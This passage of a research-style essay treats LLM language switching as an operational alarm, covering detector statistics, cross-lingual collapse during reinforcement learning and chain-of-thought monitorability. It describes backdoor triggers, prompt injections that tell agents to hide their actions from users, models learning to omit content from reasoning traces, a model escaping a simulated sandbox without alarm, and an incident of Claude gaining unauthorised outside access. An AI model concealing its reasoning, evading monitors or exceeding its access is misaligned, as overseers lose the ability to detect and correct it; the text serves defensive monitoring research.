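An attacker usually has good reason to avoid a visible switch. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who wants a backdoor to stay hidden, so the model must behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. Their German backdoor meets this condition, but it becomes obvious as soon as someone uses the trigger. An attacker who wants to steal data would prefer a backdoor that also looks normal while active. Concealment is common in prompt injection too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* lists several strategies, including telling an agent to act without revealing it to the user.

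The absence of a switch is therefore very weak evidence that a session is not under attack. Under the assumptions above, it lowers the chance of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 105,000.

A switch may still reveal a clumsy attack. Immediately after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that resembled the trigger, so a user could have set off the backdoor by accident. The French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model was also imprecise. Kulumba and colleagues found that its three words worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders, and about 70% of the time in reverse order. With prompt injection, the model could reply in the language of the hidden instructions even if the attacker meant to conceal them.

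Some attackers may also want the damage to be visible. The gibberish backdoor in the 2025 study imitates a denial-of-service attack, which aims to make a system useless. An attacker with that aim could just as well make the model respond in an unwanted language.

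## How to use switches as an alarm

A single switch is weak evidence of an attack or a software fault, because models occasionally switch languages when nothing is wrong. Operators can get much stronger evidence from the same detector by counting switches over all their traffic and comparing the total with the normal number.

### One session or all traffic

Suppose a product handles N = 1,000,000 sessions a day and a share p = 0.2% of them normally contain a switch. The expected number of sessions with a switch is Np = 2,000 a day. If sessions are independent, the standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)), or about 45. A fault that causes switches in a further 0.05% of sessions adds 500, or about 11 standard deviations, which chance would practically never produce.

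An engineer learns far less from one session than from the day's full count. On a day with this fault, four out of five switches still have ordinary causes, and a session is only 1.25 times as likely as usual to contain a switch (0.25% against 0.2%). If such faults occur on 2% of days, finding a switch in one randomly chosen session raises the probability of a fault that day to about 2.5%. The full count of 2,500 multiplies the odds of a fault by 1.25²⁵⁰⁰ × e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or roughly 10²⁵.

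The advantage depends on volume. The table keeps the same rates and changes only the number of sessions.

| Sessions a day | Normal number with a switch | Standard deviation | Added by the fault | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 4.5 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 14 | 50 | 3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 45 | 500 | 11.2 |

An excess of four standard deviations takes about 128,000 sessions, so a product with 10,000 a day would have to add up 13 days.

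Alarms on single sessions are still useful, but people cannot review them all. At five minutes each, 2,000 alarms a day would take 167 hours to review. An automatic response is more practical. The software can record the session and ask the user to confirm before an agent does something hard to undo, such as deleting files.

### How accurate the detector has to be

Detector errors harm an alarm based on a single session much more than one based on a daily count. If a detector finds every switch but also flags 1% of the sessions without one, only 17% of its single-session alarms are real. The normal daily count rises to about 12,000, with a standard deviation of 109, but the fault's 500 extra switches still raise it by 4.6 standard deviations. Missed switches harm the count less than false alarms do. A detector that finds only half the switches, with no false alarms, would report 1,000 on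 a normal day and 250 more during the fault, a rise of 7.9 standard deviations. A detector with few false alarms is therefore better for counting, even if it misses many switches.

The rule-based word check that Choo and colleagues built meets this requirement. When they inspected its detections by hand, only 0.08% were false. That share would be higher on traffic with fewer switches, but if switches were ten times rarer and false detections just as common, it would still be only about 0.8%. The inspection covered only flagged text, so it doesn't show how many switches the check missed.

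Language identification makes more errors. Meister and colleagues tested a corrected version of their tool on about 27 million lines that they had not used to tune the corrections. It mislabelled 930,576 of them, or 3.4%, far more than the share of sessions that normally contain a switch. Most errors mistook one language with plenty of training data for another, especially a closely related one. Confusion between Indonesian and Standard Malay alone accounted for 31,105 lines. A product that serves only a few distinct languages should see fewer errors, and an operator can avoid many false alarms by treating closely related pairs as one language.

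The language of a single word is even harder to identify. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) tested Meta's NLLB language identifier on a sample of very short outputs, taken from a model's intermediate layers while it translated single words. The identifier was right only 80% of the time, even though the researchers accepted any language that appeared in a mixed output. For one stray word, a script check works better when the word's script differs from that of the expected language.

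### Correcting for real traffic

The calculation so far assumes that every session has the same chance of a switch. In practice, the rate differs by language, and the mix of languages changes from day to day. Suppose 90% of sessions are in English, with a switch rate of 0.1%, and 10% are in other languages, with a rate of 1.1%. The overall rate is 0.2%. If the share of other languages rises to 15% at the weekend, the overall rate becomes 0.25%, the same rate the fault produced in the first example.

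The remedy is to predict each day's count from that day's traffic. If nₛ is the number of sessions in group s, such as Korean sessions from one country, and rₛ is that group's normal switch rate, the expected count E and the score z for an observed count O are:

E = Σₛ nₛrₛ

z = (O − E) / √E

Comparing Saturdays with Saturdays removes some further variation, because people may use the product for different tasks at weekends.

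Some variation will remain, for instance when a prompt becomes popular online. If this makes the count vary by 5% between otherwise similar days, the standard deviation rises from 45 to about 110, and the 500 extra switches amount to 4.6 standard deviations instead of 11. More traffic hardly helps, because this variation grows in proportion to the count. With ten million sessions, the excess would be only 5.0 standard deviations.

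Comparing two groups of servers on the same day avoids most of this problem, because a popular prompt would affect both groups about equally. An operator can run a new software version on a randomly chosen half of the servers and leave the old version on the rest. If a fault in the new version raises the switch rate by 0.05 percentage points, the servers running it should have about 1,250 switches and the others about 1,000, a difference of 5.6 standard deviations.

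### Building the alarm

#### Text and expected language

The scan should cover everything the model writes, including reasoning traces, tool calls and automatically generated titles. Each kind of text needs its own count of switches, because language mixing in a reasoning trace often results from training, while a switch in a final answer more often suggests another cause.

A scan can easily omit relevant text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search found three cases but missed a fourth because it left out the set of transcripts containing it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million (1.9%), and Claude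 reviewed those. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

A language alarm can use the same design. It can run a script check or language identification first, then have a model judge the doubtful cases. An operator can also insert known switches into the scanned text to measure how many the alarm finds.

The operator then uses the rules described earlier to set the expected language for each session. These rules should stay fixed, because a change such as a new exemption for English words could affect the count more than any fault. If the rules must change, the operator should rescan a few weeks of old traffic with the new ones.

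#### Base rates

Switch rates differ between models and between versions of the same model, so each version needs its own base rate for each language. A new version has no history, but the operator can estimate its base rates before launch by running saved prompts through it. At a true rate of 0.2%, 100,000 prompts would usually give an estimate between 0.17% and 0.23%. Running the same prompts through the old version shows whether the upgrade itself changed the rate.

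A base rate recorded during a fault will hide that fault. A rolling average has a similar weakness, because a slow rise in the switch rate also raises the average. The operator should therefore also compare each day's switch rate with the rate from a fixed period in which an investigation found no fault.

#### Thresholds

The right threshold depends on how many counts the operator checks. An operator that tracks ten languages across five model versions and 20 server groups has 1,000 counts to check each day. If chance variation is roughly normal, a threshold of three standard deviations above the mean would cause about 1.4 false alarms a day, and a threshold of four would cause about one a month.

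Small groups need a different calculation. A group with 1,000 sessions has about two switches a day, so an alarm set four standard deviations above that would go off at eight. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, the probability of eight or more switches in a day is 0.11%. With 1,000 such groups, that would mean about one false alarm a day. Raising the threshold to 11 switches would reduce this to about one every four months.

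To catch a fault that is too small to show in one day, the operator can add up daily scores:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when C exceeds 5. In the product with 10,000 sessions a day, the fault raises the daily score by 1.1 on average, so C would pass 5 after about nine days. Without a fault, a false alarm would occur roughly once every two and a half years if the daily scores are normally distributed.

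#### Hardware and software versions

If an operator counts switches separately for each of 20 equal server groups, a fault that adds 500 switches, all in one group, would raise that group's count from 100 to 600, an increase of 50 standard deviations.

The share of requests a fault affects can also depend on the hosting platform. When Anthropic misrouted some Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025, the share affected peaked at 16% overall, 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

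Software versions caused similar confusion in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent to three changes made between 4 March and 16 April. Each affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. One bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. An operator should therefore record each session's software version and conditions such as long pauses, so that engineers can compare switch rates by version and by condition.

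#### Raw tokens

For each flagged session, the operator should save the exact token IDs of the input and output, the sampling settings, the server, the software version and, where possible, each chosen token's probability before and after any format constraint. At four bytes per token, the IDs for 2,000 sessions a day of 10,000 tokens each take up 80 megabytes. The operator should also save a random sample of unflagged sessions, because the triage below compares the two groups.

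Saved conversations raise privacy concerns, and the same concerns slowed Anthropic's investigation in 2025. Much of this work does not require anyone to read the conversations, because software can count the switches, replay the tokens and report only the probabilities.

### What to check after an alarm

The operator should first rule out a change in the detector or the mix of traffic. The table then lists the checks in order, with the observation that distinguishes each cause from the others.

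| Check | Observation | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the exact tokens on a trusted copy | The copy gives the foreign token a much lower probability than the live system did | A serving or decoding fault |
| Repeat the request in a fresh context | The switches stop | Something in the earlier context |
| Compare with the deployment history | The excess began with one change, occurs only where that change is active, and ends when engineers undo it | That change, or an older fault that it exposed |
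| Examine the material just read | Affected sessions share a document, website or tool, and replacing its text stops the switches | Foreign-language material or a prompt injection |
| Search the training data | The excess arrived with a new model version, on every host, and the training examples contain a matching pattern | Malformed training pairs, a habit from reinforcement learning, or a backdoor |

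If an agent has taken an action that nobody requested and that would help an outsider, security staff should skip this order and investigate the session at once, because the estimate of one attack in 4,000 switches no longer applies.

#### Replay

Replaying one flagged session is not enough, because four out of five switches in the example had ordinary causes. Fifty flagged sessions would include about ten caused by the fault. A sample from the worst server group is better, because the fault caused 500 of that group's 600 switches. If the trusted copy and the live system gave the foreign token the same low probability, random sampling produced that switch.

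Small differences between the two systems are normal. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks and recorded the log probabilities of the next token. These fluctuated around an average, partly because a server processes several requests together, and the other requests slightly alter the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different chips, which is another cause of variation.

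Their solution is to take several measurements from each system, typically ten, and compare the averages. If ā₁ and ā₂ are a token's average log probabilities in the two systems, and n is the number of tokens compared, the difference between the systems is:

S = (1/n) Σ |ā₁ − ā₂|

To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, the tester pools the measurements, randomly splits them into two groups, and recalculates S, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of splits in which S is at least as large as the original. A small p-value shows that the systems differ, but an operator would still have to check whether the difference is large enough to explain the foreign token.

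#### Context and deployment history

The fresh-context test is most useful when the trusted copy also favoured the foreign token, because those switches are still unexplained after the replay.

Engineers can misread the deployment history when several changes overlap. In 2026, two unrelated experiments made one of the Claude Code bugs hard for Anthropic to reproduce. One experiment, which changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers used. Engineers should therefore copy an affected session's experiment settings as well as its software version. To test a suspected change fairly, they can undo it on a random half of the servers and compare the two halves.

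A capable model can also help search the deployment history. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the code changes that had introduced the bug, along with the surrounding code, it found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

#### Material and training data

To find a suspicious source, the operator can compare what the model read in flagged and unflagged sessions. If it read a certain help page in 30% of flagged sessions and only 1% of the others, the page is worth investigating. The page may just come up more often for users who write in two languages, so the operator still has to replace its text and rerun the requests to check whether the page causes the switches.

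Training data comes last because searching it can be slow and most operators have no access to it. Those with access can start by looking for mismatched pairs like the ones in the Opus case.

### Other cheap signals

Several other signals take little or no extra computing.

| Signal | Extra cost | Faults it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language switch | A script check on each response | Corrupted token selection, malformed training pairs | Many ordinary switches |
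| Perplexity | None if the server saves token probabilities | Text that the model finds improbable | Barely changes after one bad token |
| Log-probability test | A few tokens an hour | Small changes to the model or server | Does not show whether quality fell |
| Repetition | A search for repeated passages | Endless loops | Legitimate repetition in code and tables |
| Malformed tool calls | None, since the software already reads each call | Broken formats, missing control tokens | Covers only responses with tool calls |
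| Swearing in reasoning traces | A word search | Agents stuck on hard tasks | Absent from most failures |

#### Perplexity and log probabilities

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model. For n tokens, each with probability pᵢ given the text before it, it is:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ )

Perplexity is averaged over the whole answer, so a short switch barely changes it when the answer is long. If 500 tokens each have a probability of 0.7, the perplexity is 1.43. Replacing one of them with a foreign token whose probability is 0.0001 raises it only to 1.45. The lowest token probability in the answer is a better signal, although rare names and numbers also score low. Neither measure will detect a switch to which the model assigns a high probability, such as a Russian reply from a model trained on malformed pairs. A repetition loop lowers perplexity, because repeated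 text is easy to predict.

The alarm has to use probabilities from before the faulty step. In the earlier masking example, the mask inflated the Korean word's probability, so a perplexity calculated after masking would look normal.

Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities instead of answers to test the system. Their method sends the same one-letter prompt at regular intervals and applies the test described above to the first token of the reply. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly tests would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for comparing longer sampled answers and $332 for asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

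The comparison used 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. Each method's score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the method rates an altered model as more different than an unaltered one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The log-probability test scored 0.915, the algebra questions 0.878 and the sampled answers 0.670.

The researchers also monitored 189 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a particular model) for more than four months. The method detected 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) considers low-cost monitoring by users with no special access to the model.

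A one-letter prompt is probably the best cheap test of whether something changed for a customer without access to the servers. It doesn't show that the change did any harm. It would also miss a fault that appears only in tool calls or long sessions, which counting language switches might reveal.

#### Repetition and malformed tool calls

A repetition check can save money as well as reveal a fault. *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), a report by the model-testing company Vals AI, describes an agent assigned to calculate an asteroid's orbit. The agent wrote a single reply of more than 500,000 characters that repeated the same few sentences, then kept looping for another 37 steps until its context window was full. A rule that stopped any response after, say, ten copies of the same long passage would have ended the loop much earlier.

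Malformed tool calls are direct evidence of harm, because the tools do not run. An operator who ignored foreign text and counted only malformed calls would have caught many of the failures with gambling phrases, but not the Korean ending from Codex, which was in ordinary prose. An operator should count both malformed calls and language switches, but should not treat them as independent evidence when they occur together, since a single missing control token could cause both.

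#### Swearing

Vals AI has also measured how often swearing accompanies failure, using 200,353 runs by 102 models (*Who Else Gives a F*ck?*, 2026). A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Swearing appeared in the reasoning or messages of 14 models, most often in Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, where it occurred in 8.2% of runs. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports that the runs with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% of all runs.

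That gap may come partly from the tasks. Half of the runs in which MiMo V2.6 Pro swore came from one benchmark, where the agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The model swore in 133 of its 198 runs there. If most runs on that benchmark fail, swearing will be linked to failure even if it doesn't help predict which of those runs fail.

The figures for a single model are easier to interpret. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, wrote "fuck" in 50 of 2,655 runs. Vals AI graded 48 of those 50, and 46 failed, so the odds of failure were 23 to 1. About 75% of all graded runs failed, which is odds of 3 to 1. This difference is imprecise because only two of the graded runs with the word succeeded. Run length may also explain part of it, because the word never appeared in runs of fewer than 100 steps.

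A run with swearing will probably fail, but an alarm based on swearing would miss nearly every failure, because 96% of failed runs contained none. Vals AI concluded from the 96% figure that swearing does not predict failure. TechSpot's headline gives the opposite impression, and the numbers are compatible with both. No comparable figures exist for language switches, so it is unclear whether switching or swearing is the better sign that an agent is failing its task.

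Swearing also shows why each model version needs its own base rate. On one set of command-line tasks, MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 19 of 198 runs and its predecessor, V2.5 Pro, in none of 198. All 14 models that swore came out on or after 16 July 2026. An operator who kept the old base rate would have mistaken the upgrade for a fault. The reports also support counting runs instead of words, because two runs produced 241 of Inkling 2 Small's 316 uses of "fuck".

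### Language features as an earlier signal

An operator with access to a model's activations could watch for a rise in a language feature before any foreign text appears. This can take little computation. For Qwen3-8B, calculating one feature's pre-activation at one layer takes 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with roughly eight billion for running the model. Running the whole sparse autoencoder at that layer would add about 3% to the model's computation.

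Preparing the alarm takes more work. Someone has to train an autoencoder for the model, find the features for each language and change the serving software to read activations. The autoencoders released with *Qwen-Scope* cover seven models, but six of these are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. An operator would have to check that the features still work in the version that customers use.

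The false-alarm rate is the main unknown, because the published averages cover only responses that switched languages. If the feature passed a threshold before 90% of switches and in 1% of other responses, a million responses with a switch rate of 0.2% would produce 1,800 correct warnings and 9,980 false alarms. Only about 15% of the warnings would be right.

To measure the false alarm rate, an operator can run the feature on ordinary responses that stayed in the expected language. If none of 10,000 responses passes the threshold, the rate is probably below 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 false alarms per million responses. Requested translations need a separate test.

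The warning may come only a few tokens before the switch. That leaves enough time for software to save the model's internal state for later study, but not for a person to intervene.

### What the alarm misses

Many faults do not change the language a model writes in. The three Claude Code changes in 2026 lowered the default amount of reasoning, repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, and told the model to write less. Anthropic reports that users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, but it mentions no foreign text. The changes were in the products built around the model and did not affect the API that other developers use, so a log-probability test of the API would have missed them too. The 2025 routing error also had no reported effect on language, although about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

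The count will also miss short switches between languages in the same script, such as English and Spanish. Treating Indonesian and Malay as one language prevents false alarms but hides every real switch between them. Faults are also harder to detect in languages with little traffic. If a product has 500 Burmese sessions a day and one normally contains a switch, a fault would have to cause switches in several more sessions before the count became unusual.

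Multilingual users create the opposite problem. Suppose that 5% of a million daily sessions come from people who write in two languages, and that the detector wrongly flags 10% of those. This adds 5,000 false detections to the 2,000 real switches. Excluding these users would remove the false detections, but the alarm would then miss any fault that affects only them. Counting their sessions separately, with their own base rate, could still reveal such a fault.

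## Whether to suppress language switching

Developers will usually want to stop a model from switching languages, because switching can make its answers unreadable to users and its reasoning traces unreadable to people who check them for mistakes or misconduct. But suppressing the switching can lower accuracy and hide a sign of some other fault.

### Cross-lingual collapse

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) has the most detailed measurements of how much suppressing language switching reduces accuracy. It describes "cross-lingual collapse", in which a model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) becomes more accurate while its reasoning drifts into the language that dominated its original training data.

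The researchers translated GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, into five languages. They trained three small models on each translation with GRPO, the algorithm used for R1-Zero, and rewarded only correct answers. OLMo 2 1B had been trained mainly on English text, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B were multilingual. The table shows percentage accuracy and the percentage of words in the question's language after training, with changes in percentage points in brackets.

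| Language | OLMo: accuracy | OLMo: share | Llama: accuracy | Llama: share | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 59.8 (+34.3) | 0.3 (−75.5) | 69.4 (+7.4) | 94.1 (−1.4) | 63.4 (+1.3) | 92.9 (+0.6) |
| Japanese | 52.6 (+45.4) | 2.3 (−83.9) | 62.6 (+6.6) | 96.4 (−0.6) | 43.1 (+7.5) | 95.8 (−0.7) |
| Korean | 46.5 (+39.9) | 14.3 (−79.4) | 61.3 (+14.5) | 82.4 (−8.1) | 42.2 (+3.5) | 94.3 (−2.4) |
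| Thai | 29.7 (+27.2) | 1.4 (−80.3) | 74.6 (+16.3) | 84.1 (−10.1) | 68.3 (+31.7) | 8.3 (−78.9) |
| Ukrainian | 45.2 (+37.8) | 0.3 (−75.5) | 70.9 (+17.1) | 0.3 (−82.6) | 39.7 (+4.9) | 99.3 (+0.5) |

OLMo switched to English in every language, Llama only in Ukrainian and Qwen only in Thai. These seven cases had the largest gains in accuracy. In Llama's Ukrainian run, the switch and the jump in accuracy both happened between steps 100 and 250. But Llama gained almost as much in Thai while keeping 84% of its words in Thai, so a large gain does not always require switching to English.

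Two larger models behaved similarly. OLMo 2 7B gained 58.3 points in Korean while its share of Korean words fell to 0.2%. Llama 3.1 8B gained about 8 points in both Korean and Chinese and kept more than 90% of its words in the right language.

Training on harder problems can cause a collapse in a previously stable model. Qwen still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean after 2,000 training steps on GSM8K, but that share fell to 14.5% when harder problems were added to the training set. Accuracy on a Korean version of MATH500 was 46.7% with the harder problems and 27.1% without them. Fine-tuning on Korean solutions to the same problems kept the model in Korean, but its accuracy was only 30.9%.

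The researchers conclude that the collapsed models solve problems through their stronger English. They report that OLMo 2 7B, after training in Chinese, could also solve in English 95.7% of the problems it solved in Chinese. This is weak evidence because, judging from their figures, the share was already 93.7% before training. It is more convincing that a model lost accuracy when they stopped it from using English.

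### The price of keeping the original language

The researchers tried several ways to keep Llama 3.2 3B in Ukrainian. One was a language-consistency reward like DeepSeek's, at half the weight of a correct answer:

r = r_correct + 0.5 × (share of words in Ukrainian)

A correct answer entirely in Ukrainian therefore earns 1.5, a correct answer in English earns 1, and a wrong answer in Ukrainian earns 0.5. The table compares this method with others on the Ukrainian GSM8K.

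| Training method | Accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Added reward for the share of Ukrainian | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Fixed bonus if at least half the words are Ukrainian | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| Discarding responses that are at least half English | 63.8% | 88.0% |
| Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 instead of 1 | 65.6% | 81.2% |
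| Sampling with a nucleus threshold of 0.8 instead of 1 | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Training on Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English | 63.5% | 79.6% |

Every method that kept the model in Ukrainian lowered the score by 5 to 9 points but preserved between half and two-thirds of the gain from training. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so differences of one or two points between the methods could be due to chance. Adding only Korean to the Ukrainian problems did not prevent the collapse.

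The loss was larger on MATH500, where the original model scored 35.6% in Ukrainian and ordinary RLVR raised this to 47.6%. The score was only 37.4% with the lower temperature, so most of the gain disappeared. It was 33.2% with four training languages, which is lower than before training.

How much performance a model loses when it is kept from switching languages probably depends on how well it reasons in the language it has to use, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Today's largest models are much better at Ukrainian than Llama 3.2 3B, so they would probably lose less, but no comparable measurements exist for them.

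### Letting a model choose its reasoning language

A developer can let training determine which language works best for a model instead of imposing one. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ExpLang* with Qwen3-4B, which normally reasons in English. They had found that attempts vary more when they are made in several languages. When a related model, Qwen3-8B, made 12 attempts in English at each MATH500 problem, at least one was right on 90.6% of problems. When it made one attempt in each of 12 other languages, at least one was right on 93.4%, although average accuracy per attempt was lower (75.0%, compared with 77.8% in English).

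Gao and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to name a language in a tag and then reason in it. During the first quarter of reinforcement learning, they gave a bonus for languages the model was using less often. After that, a response earned a bonus if another response in the same language was correct. The model reasoned in many languages during the first stage but had mostly returned to English by the end.

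The final model scored slightly higher than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, with 91.5% against 91.4% on MATH500 and 31.9% against 30.8% on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. The larger benefit was control over the language it reasoned in. When Gao and colleagues instructed the model to reason in one of the 12 other languages, it did so more than 99% of the time, compared with about 66% for the ordinary model.

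The model was still less accurate when it followed a prescribed language than when it chose freely, scoring 85.7% on MATH500 and 27.3% on AIME 2025 with a prescribed language. A version that received the bonus for variety throughout training had almost no such gap on MATH500 (87.5% with a prescribed language, 88.0% with a free choice), but its best accuracy was lower. Gao and colleagues also limited responses to 4,096 tokens. Before reinforcement learning, responses on AIME 2025 averaged 4,047 tokens, so the limit must have cut many of them short. Using another language could affect accuracy differently under a higher limit.

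Developers can also train models to mix languages on purpose. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes models trained to reason mostly in English but keep names, quotations and key terms in Korean. These models outperformed versions that reasoned only in English or only in Korean in most comparisons, so a blanket ban on mixing is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy.

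### Where to intervene

| Intervention | Main advantage | Main drawback | Effect on the warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Quick and reversible | Models do not always comply | Partly lost |
| Decoding limit | Can block whole scripts | Can lower accuracy; misses languages that share a script | Kept if the software records blocked tokens |
| Repair of training data | Removes the cause | The developer has to find the bad data and retrain | Kept for other faults |
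| Reward based on final answers | Leaves the reasoning language free | May also change the traces | Lost in answers |
| Reward based on traces | Makes traces readable | Can lower accuracy and distort traces | Lost in traces |

The easiest way to try to suppress switching is to instruct the model, but an instruction made no difference to Claude Opus 4.5's tendency to stay in the earlier language of a conversation. Reasoning traces may be harder to steer than answers. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over their traces. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. Instructions about language may therefore work better in newer models,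 but the same control could help a model keep incriminating content out of its trace.

Decoding limits are more reliable, but they can lower accuracy, as in the MATH500 experiment described earlier. A bug in them can also cause switches, as happened in Codex. An operator who uses a language filter should log each time it blocks the model's top-ranked token, because a sudden rise in these blocks is as informative as a rise in visible switches.

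Most users mainly need an answer they can read, so a reward based only on the final answer is enough for them. Rewards based on traces are more controversial. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that monitoring traces is a valuable but fragile way to detect an intention to misbehave, and that developers should consider how their decisions affect it. Anthropic tries not to influence traces directly during reinforcement learning, but it disclosed that a technical error had made the reward for Claude Opus 4.6 depend on them in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes.

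A language-consistency reward doesn't penalise any particular thought, so it is probably less harmful than a penalty for suspicious content. But a model that reasons poorly in the required language could get the reward by writing less. In the Ukrainian experiment, the researchers gave their fixed bonus only to responses of more than ten words, so that the model couldn't get it with a short piece of Ukrainian.

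### Whether suppression hides other faults

Training a model not to switch languages can stop the switching without correcting its cause. Suppose Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.6 to answer every English prompt in English but left the malformed pairs in the data. The model might still have treated the author of the distressed message as a Russian speaker, and perhaps suggested a helpline in Russia. That mistake would be harder to notice than a reply in Russian. Removing the malformed pairs would address it directly.

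Training also cannot fix faulty software. In the earlier masking example, a bug left a Korean word and "dict" as the only possible continuations of "The function returns a". If training had made the Korean word almost impossible, the same bug would nearly always produce "dict". The user would get a fluent but possibly false statement about the code, and a language detector would not flag it.

Suppression could also improve an alarm by removing harmless switches. In the earlier example of a million sessions a day, a fault added 500 switches to the usual 2,000, an excess of 11 standard deviations. If suppression cuts the usual number to 100 but does not affect switches caused by the fault, the same 500 extra switches equal 50 standard deviations. If it reduces both by the same factor, the fault adds only 25 switches, or 2.5 standard deviations, and the alarm would probably miss it.

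No published experiment appears to have tested which of these happens. A researcher could plant malformed pairs in a model's training data, train one copy to avoid foreign-language replies, retrain another without the pairs, and compare them to see whether the first still represents English-speaking users as foreign or gives them advice meant for another country. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated their German backdoor's output in Pythia, but this does not settle the question, because the trigger could still have had other effects. SASFT also suppresses the internal language feature, so it could disable an alarm based on that feature as well as one based on the text.

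Research on other kinds of hidden reasoning suggests that some of the damage is reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes three models whose traces had become less useful to monitors, in one case because of training against a monitor. Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues rewarded traces for having high mutual information with the model's output, so that reading the trace makes the output easier to predict. Monitoring improved in all three models. The method would not necessarily stop language mixing, because a Chinese trace can be as informative about an answer as an English one.

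Until someone runs the direct experiment, it is safer to look for bad data and software faults first and suppress only the switches that remain. The developer should also keep a copy of the model from before suppression. If training on new data causes switches in that copy but not in the suppressed model, the data needs checking.

### Whether mixed traces are harder to oversee

A mixed trace is harder to read for a person who does not know all its languages. A translation helps, but it takes time and can introduce errors, especially where a technical distinction depends on a single foreign word. But developers increasingly use another language model as the monitor, and a capable multilingual model may have little trouble reading a mixture of English and Chinese.

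*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) does not allow for this difference. It gives a trace a legibility score of zero whenever the trace is not in the language of the prompt, on the grounds that a monitor should flag an unexpected switch as an anomaly. The researchers acknowledge that this rule may fail for translation tasks and for models that reason mainly in another language. A low score therefore shows that a switch occurred, but not that a monitor failed to understand the trace.

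The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability more broadly in its *Technical primer* (2026), as how well an observer can tell from all the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties this depends on are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

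The Chinese news site Phoenix gives AISI's main figures in 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI learns 'mental arithmetic' and can evade monitoring?"):

- Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous maximum was about six minutes.
- Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.
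- Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped from the weakest simulated sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor saw only its actions. This was a pre-release version without safeguards, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused.

None of these results concerns the language of a trace, but they suggest that language is a minor part of the problem, because a trace can be in clear English and still omit the reasoning that matters. A readable trace also doesn't help a monitor that has access only to actions.

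A trace written entirely in English can still be obscure. *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"; Techno 之王, 2026) recounts an interview with Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for safety. Schoen described traces full of words such as "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade", and estimated that their meaning was close to ordinary English only about a third of the time. Such a trace would still receive the maximum language-consistency reward.

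The research lacks a direct comparison of how well monitors read mixed-language and single-language traces. A researcher could take traces with known misconduct, translate the foreign-language parts, and measure how often people and model monitors detect the misconduct in each version. Without such a test, little evidence supports the claim that mixing languages makes model monitoring less reliable.

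### Testing whether the wording carries hidden information

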